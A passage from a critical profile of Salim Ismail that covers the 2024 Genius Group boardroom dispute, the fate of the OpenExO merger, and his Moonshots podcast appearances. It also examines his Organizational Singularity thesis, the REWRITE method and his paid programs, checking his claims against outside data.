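In Genius Group's *Form 6-K* (2024) of 24 September, Hamilton reported that Moe had tried to hold a board meeting without telling him or at least one other director. The meeting purported to dismiss Hamilton as chief executive, but the company's lawyers in Singapore advised that the meeting and any decisions made there were invalid. Hamilton added that shareholders of LZG had accused Moe and a colleague, Peter Ritz, of breaking LZG's governance rules, including when it issued shares to the two men. Genius Group dismissed Ritz from its staff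 and began an investigation.

The next day Hamilton wrote an open letter to the board, which he published with Genius Group's *Form 6-K* (2024) of 25 September. He said some observers had called the meeting an "illegal board room coup", and asked for a shareholder vote to remove every director who had taken part. He also claimed a contractual right to about 5.5 million more shares, which would make him the largest shareholder, with over 20% of the company. He announced legal action against Moe and Ritz, but not Ismail.

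The board met on 30 September and seems to have reached a compromise. Genius Group's *Form 6-K* (2024) of 1 October records that Moe resigned as chairman, Ismail replaced him, and Hamilton stayed on as chief executive. The board also set up two committees, both including Ismail. One was to investigate the allegations in Hamilton's two notices. The other had to approve everything the company told the public, and only Ismail, or the company's securities lawyers with his consent, could release it. Hamilton therefore needed permission to keep making his case through official notices.

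By the company's later account, Ismail and another director, Riaz Shah, had both taken part in the disputed meeting. They now held two of the three seats on the committee that was to investigate it, so they would have been judging their own conduct.

Ismail was chairman for only nine days. On 9 October he resigned as chairman and director, along with Moe, Shah and Richard Berman. Genius Group's *Form 6-K* (2024) of 15 October gives the reasons, as Hamilton's side saw them. Senior managers and some shareholders had asked the four to go, on the grounds that they had breached their duties to the company. The accusations did not all concern the same people:

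| Accusation | Directors accused |
|---|---|
| Holding an invalid meeting on 22 September and signing an unauthorized document to replace Hamilton with Moe | All four, including Ismail |
| Interfering with Hamilton's work as chief executive | All four, including Ismail |
| Failing to declare a conflict of interest over the purchase from LZG | Moe |
| Failing to declare a conflict of interest as subjects of a whistleblower's report | Moe and Berman |

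Genius Group accused Ismail of trying to remove the chief executive improperly, but not of hiding a financial interest. These claims come from the side that won, and the notice cites no court ruling to support them. Ismail does not seem to have given his own account in public.

The four directors also made up a majority of the board, which appears to have had six members. They could probably have outvoted Hamilton at a properly called meeting, so the case against them over the meeting is mainly about procedure. A board can replace a chief executive, and Genius Group's losses might have given directors a reason to consider it. But leaving two directors out of such a meeting is a serious fault, and it gave Hamilton a strong argument for undoing the result.

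Genius Group appointed four new directors on 12 October, and Hamilton became chairman as well as chief executive. He still introduced himself by both titles when the company presented its 2024 results to investors.

### What became of the merger

Ismail has not been chairman of Genius Group since 9 October 2024, and the company's merger with OpenExO very probably never closed. Some biographies still say that the two companies merged in 2024 and that he is chairman.

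Genius Group's annual report for 2025 provides the best evidence on the merger. Its glossary covers the group's businesses in some detail, including a café in Bali and a home childcare provider in New Zealand, but it doesn't list OpenExO. The report's company history, which goes through acquisitions year by year, doesn't mention OpenExO either. The glossary is not meant to be complete, so these omissions are not quite proof that the merger never went through, but a company would be unlikely to list a café it had bought and leave out a global network of 36,000 people.

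The FatBrain purchase also fell through, according to Genius Group, and led to several lawsuits and an arbitration. Genius Group blamed its sharp fall in revenue in 2024 on a shift to AI education that it made in expectation of the deal. OpenExO was still running programs under its own name in 2026.

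## Podcast, talks and The Organizational Singularity, 2025 and 2026

### Moonshots

By 2026 Ismail was a regular panelist on Moonshots, Diamandis's podcast about AI and other fast-improving technologies. *The Organizational Singularity* (Ismail, 2026), his slides for a talk to chief executives that May, lists the panel as Ismail, Diamandis, the investor Dave Blundin and the computer scientist Alexander Wissner-Gross. Emad Mostaque, who co-founded the image-generation company Stability AI, often joins them. In episode 258, published on 26 May, Diamandis and Ismail talked for an hour about Ismail's next book, according to The Bleeding Edge's *Architected around intelligence, not hierarchy* (2026).

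Ismail described his views more fully in a 2026 interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *The AI Comet Has Struck*. He shares the panel's optimism but argues with Diamandis about humanoid robots. He sees no reason to give a robot two arms and two legs when it could have four arms and wheels. He accepts that a human shape suits many household jobs, but expects specialized robots to prevail over humanoids. He also thinks humanoids will take much longer than the couple of years Elon Musk predicts, because of legal liability and the number of unusual situations they must handle. He quotes Wissner-Gross's view that knowledge work is "cooked", but expects people to find other work.

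### AGI and the singularity

Ismail rejects the idea of AGI. "I call B.S. on the whole thing," he told Info-Tech Research Group. He had counted 14 definitions, and he thinks nobody can test for general intelligence without first knowing what intelligence is. IQ tests, he said, measure only how fast people think and how well they connect concepts, while a business leader also relies on emotional judgment. He thinks people wrongly lump several things together as intelligence: finding patterns in data, evolution, the collective intelligence of markets, moving around in the physical world, and consciousness. He considers what people call AI today to be mostly pattern-finding.

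A vague term can still be useful, though Ismail is right that the definitions conflict. A company can find out whether AI does most of its employees' tasks well without settling what consciousness is, and Ismail's forecasts about companies depend on whether it does. It is also hard to reconcile his view that AI is mostly pattern-finding with his prediction that it will soon plan, decide and act across whole companies. He himself cited Kurzweil's forecast of AGI by 2029 when he promoted the merger with Genius Group in 2024.

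He gives no date for AGI, but he thinks the singularity has already started. He argues that AI now changes faster than people can absorb, so every model of what comes next fails. He dislikes the stricter definition of the singularity as the point when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence.

### "Doubling every 8 to 10 weeks"

In the same interview Ismail said that AI was doubling every 8 to 10 weeks, perhaps faster than any earlier technology. He did not say what was doubling, but he probably meant what a given sum of money buys, since he had just given doubling times for the price-performance of drones and the resolution of brain scans. At that pace AI would improve 37-fold to 90-fold each year.

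The claim is far too high for hardware. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The claim is much more plausible for prices. An earlier Epoch AI study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), found that the price of reaching a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The median was 50-fold, equivalent to a halving about every nine weeks.

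So Ismail may have had a real trend in mind, but he exaggerated it. He then compared AI's progress to a sheet of paper folded 50 times, which would be thick enough to reach most of the way to the sun. Fifty doublings at his rate would take less than ten years and make AI about a quadrillion times better for the money, and a few years of falling prices are not good evidence that this will happen.

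### Jobs, risks and government

Ismail expects AI to remove most of the jobs in a typical company without causing mass unemployment. He told Info-Tech Research Group that companies would need only 20 to 30% of their present staff, but that there would be five times as many companies. Total employment would then stay the same or grow by up to half, but only if the new companies had about as many employees as the existing ones had after the cuts. However, he also predicted billion-dollar companies of five to ten people.

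Ismail bases his case on history but gets some of it wrong. He said that cash machines made bank branches ten times cheaper to run, so banks opened ten times as many and the number of tellers did not change. The economist James Bessen, who made this example well known, found a much smaller effect. Between 1988 and 2004, the average American urban branch went from about 20 tellers to 13, while the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The total number of tellers therefore stayed roughly steady for a time, but it has since fallen a long way. Ismail also named Sweden as a country with many robots and very low unemployment, but Swedish unemployment was above 8% in 2024, among the highest rates in the European Union.

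Ismail admits that he wears "rose colored glasses", but his June 2026 draft of *The Organizational Singularity* is gloomier. It cites a projection that the United States and Europe will be 155 million jobs short within a decade. It also cites a 13% fall since 2022 in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. He does not explain how these figures fit with what he told Info-Tech.

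The risk he stresses most is that institutions will fail before they can adapt. He expects about ten dangerous years in which schools, courts, the press and governments cannot keep up. He argues that democracies take time to persuade voters, so people turn to strongmen who act quickly but may choose badly. He wants governments to test new policies in small areas with looser rules, as Dubai does with its economic free zones, and then expand the ones that work. He also favors a universal basic income, though he doubts governments will introduce one until they have no choice.

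Ismail takes the danger from AI systems themselves less seriously. He treats robots taking over as a Hollywood plot and blames much of the fear of new technology on the amygdala, a part of the brain that reacts to threats. His example is the self-driving car, which people want to ban until it is safe even though drunk drivers kill people now. This is a fair point about cars, because crashes can be counted and compared, but it helps less with an AI system that might pursue goals its makers did not intend, because the accidents it might cause have not happened yet.

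### The argument of The Organizational Singularity

Ismail planned *The Organizational Singularity* as a paper, and said he did not think he had another book in him. By June 2026 it had grown to book length and reached version 24, which OpenExO's *Organizational Singularity Markdown File (v24)* presents as the draft of an upcoming book. No finished edition seems to have come out by early December 2026.

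The title refers to the point at which AI makes it so cheap to coordinate work that companies must be rebuilt around AI. The argument starts with the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why companies exist. A business could hire a freelancer for every job, but each time it would have to find someone, agree on a price and check the work. Employing people avoids much of that cost. A company therefore grows until organizing one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

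Ismail argues that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, bring the cost of searching, negotiating and monitoring close to zero. This leaves little work for layers of managers who pass information up and down. He thinks this can happen without AGI, as long as agents can improve the workflows they run, for instance by rewriting their own instructions after each round and keeping the version that works best.

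He concludes that AI makes Coase's argument obsolete, which doesn't follow. In Coase's theory, the size of a company depends on how the cost of hiring outsiders compares with the cost of managing employees, and AI lowers both. Companies should shrink if hiring outsiders becomes cheaper faster, and grow if managing does. Coase expected the telephone to make companies larger for this second reason. Ismail needs to show that outside costs will fall further, but he mostly shows that coordination in general is getting cheaper. He does acknowledge that new costs appear, such as checking what agents produce and deciding which ones to trust.

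In his account, the company's main remaining role is to take responsibility. He uses the term "Fiduciary Wedge" for the gap between what AI can do and what it can be held accountable for. Agents make routine, reversible decisions, while a named person is accountable for the consequential ones. The Bleeding Edge objected that people who supervise agents and settle conflicts between them sound a lot like middle managers, so fewer middle-management jobs may disappear than Ismail expects.

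Ismail advises companies with more than 50 employees to build an AI-run copy of one workflow, which he calls an Edge Twin, outside their core business rather than rebuild the core itself. A team of three to five people should build it and report directly to the chief executive. The advice goes back to his time at Yahoo. He told Info-Tech that he "built" the company's incubator, though Caterina Fake had started it, and that he spent all his time there fighting the rest of the company.

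### REWRITE, step by step

Ismail's method for building an Edge Twin is called REWRITE, and his main example is paying suppliers' invoices. In an ordinary company, someone checks each invoice against the original order and the record of goods received, gets it approved and sends the money. The method has six steps:

1. Backcast. Executives spend two or three days describing the company they would build from scratch today, then work backward from it. In that company, correct invoices might go through without anyone touching them.
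2. Assess. Leaders score the company from 1 to 10 on eight measures, such as how many decisions software can make alone. Engineers set up a small system to run agents and record what they do.
3. Extract. An agent interviews the accounts staff about how they really work, including unwritten rules such as which supplier tends to bill twice. The team also lists all the data the workflow needs. Ismail admits that these employees are helping to build their own replacement, and wants companies to be open with them about it.
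4. Strip. The company removes pointless approvals and scores each remaining task by how well agents could do it. If three managers sign every invoice but only one reads it, two signatures can go.
5. Build. Agents process the same invoices as the existing staff for at least 30 days, or 60 to 90 for harder work, and the company compares the results with targets it set beforehand. Whenever a person overrules an agent, the team records why. If the agents do better, the company shuts down the old process.
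6. Rewire. The company moves more workflows across and reorganizes its staff into small teams, with each manager responsible for 20 or more people instead of about six.

In Ismail's example, agents can approve a payment of up to $10,000 if the invoice, order and goods record all match. An analyst checks payments between $10,000 and $50,000, the financial controller those up to $250,000, and the chief financial officer anything larger. Suspected fraud goes to a person whatever the amount.

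The fifth step, a side-by-side trial with targets fixed in advance, is the best part of the method. It is a much fairer test than the Fortune 100 comparison Ismail used to promote his previous book.

Other parts kept changing. In a March 2026 summary from OpenExO, REWRITE had seven steps, one for each letter. By June it had six, whose initials no longer spell the word. In May, according to The Bleeding Edge, Ismail told companies to give the Edge Twin its own copy of their data, but in the June draft he advises against this. He was already trying the method on paying clients while he revised it.

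The theory is also hard to disprove. Ismail expects most Edge Twins to fail, as most start-ups do, and warns companies not to take a failure as evidence against the approach. He proposes one public test, a comparison by 2028 of companies that built Edge Twins with companies that bought AI assistants for their existing business, but he does not say which measure to use.

### A hundred times better, with a tenth of the staff

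Frey (2026), a futurist, wrote that Ismail claims companies that survive the change will perform a hundred times better than those that don't. In the slides for *The Organizational Singularity Presentation from 24 August 2026*, Ismail called the firm of 2036 "100x more Performant", with 50 people doing ten times the work that 500 did in 2024. That is a hundredfold rise in output per employee, but only a tenfold rise in the firm's total output. The Bleeding Edge, summarizing the May podcast, instead reported a hundredfold gain per year in a single workflow and attributed the figure to Ismail's own modeling.

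Ismail's worked examples fall short of the headline claim. An imaginary manufacturer in the June draft goes from 28,000 employees to 3,200 and produces four times as much, which is 35 times the output per person. The gain is smaller for invoices. Ismail writes that staff now spend 11 minutes on each invoice, and that agents would cut this to under 30 seconds for all but the 5 to 10% that need human judgment. If those still take 11 minutes each, the saving is at most twentyfold, even if the rest take no staff time.

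The staffing figures also vary. Ismail told Info-Tech that companies would shed 70 to 80% of their staff, and the August slide implies 90%. In The Bleeding Edge's summary, most surviving companies keep 20 to 25% of their staff, and about 10% in marketing. The summary also describes companies cutting 90% of middle managers but only 20% of executives and front-line workers. Those cuts would add up to a 75% reduction only if nearly four-fifths of all employees were middle managers. The mistake could be in the summary rather than in what Ismail said.

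Cognition Labs, which sells an AI programmer, is the only company on the August slide that supports the hundredfold claim. Its annualized revenue grew 73-fold, but it started from about $1 million and sold a new product in a booming market, so its growth is weak evidence of what happens when an old company reorganizes. The June draft has better examples. The payments company Klarna used AI to do the work of 700 customer service staff, though in 2025 it began hiring people for that work again after quality fell. Block, another payments company, cut about 40% of its workforce in early 2026. That is about half the cut Ismail predicts, and it doesn't show that the remaining employees can do all the work.

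Surveys of companies show far smaller effects so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. AI has improved a great deal since then, and the executives may well be underestimating its effects, but a 1.4% gain is far below a hundredfold increase.

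Ismail has a reasonable reply to such results. He points out that factories got little from electricity for decades because owners replaced the steam engine but kept the old layout. Productivity jumped only after they rearranged the factory floor around small motors. He thinks today's companies are making the same mistake by adding AI to an old structure. This could explain why the gains are small so far, but it doesn't support a figure of 100. In the boom he cites, from 1919 to 1929, productivity rose by 5.4% a year, or about 70% in total.

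### What Ismail sells

Ismail has a direct commercial interest in this forecast because he sells help to executives who believe it. That is a reason to want independent evidence, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

The most expensive product is the Organizational Singularity Pilot, a $120,000, 90-day program in which OpenExO's team helps a client build its first AI-run workflow. OpenExO's *ExO Leap*, a sales page from November 2026, reports that more than 400 companies applied for ten places and that the pilot sold out. If all ten clients paid full price, the pilot brought in $1.2 million.

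ExO Leap is the cheaper version, at $7,500 a month with the first three months paid in advance. Clients do the building themselves, with a coach, a weekly call with other chief executives, and working sessions with Ismail. They aim to have one workflow running within 60 days. OpenExO refunds the first month if a client does the required work but hasn't selected, mapped and scored a workflow by the end of that month. The refund covers only planning, so a client whose agents later fail gets nothing back. A membership called ExO Pro, with courses and other materials, costs $720 a month.

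Ismail presented Leap at the end of his August talk, after showing the audience how 136 founders and executives had scored their own companies. The scores put 31% of the companies in a band called "Survival Risk" and 22% in "Ready to Transform". The questions and the bands both come from Ismail's own framework, so the scores are not independent evidence that the companies are in danger. In August he said the first group of ten would start in early September, but the Leap page was still advertising places in it in November, which suggests that many of the 400 applicants were reluctant to pay.

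The page also describes OpenExO as "Trusted by 40,000+ organizations". Ismail told Info-Tech that OpenExO's community had 44,000 people, so the figure on the page seems to be for individual members rather than organizations.

He also earns money from the same ideas by giving talks to business audiences and running a live workshop, The 10x Shift. Ismail (2025) advertised that year's last session as a chance to reflect on personal purpose, with no recordings. unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 678* introduces him as co-founder and partner of the fund Exponential Venture Capital, but it is unclear how much money the fund manages or what it has invested in.

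OpenExO does not seem to have published any results from the pilot. The Bleeding Edge noted in May that the four companies then taking part had reported none, and neither the August slides nor the November sales page includes any. Ismail estimates that a company with 2,000 employees would spend $2 million to $5 million on an Edge Twin in the first year, and that the new operation would take 18 to 30 months to become cheaper than the old one. A 90-day pilot can therefore show that the agents work, but is too short to show that they save money.
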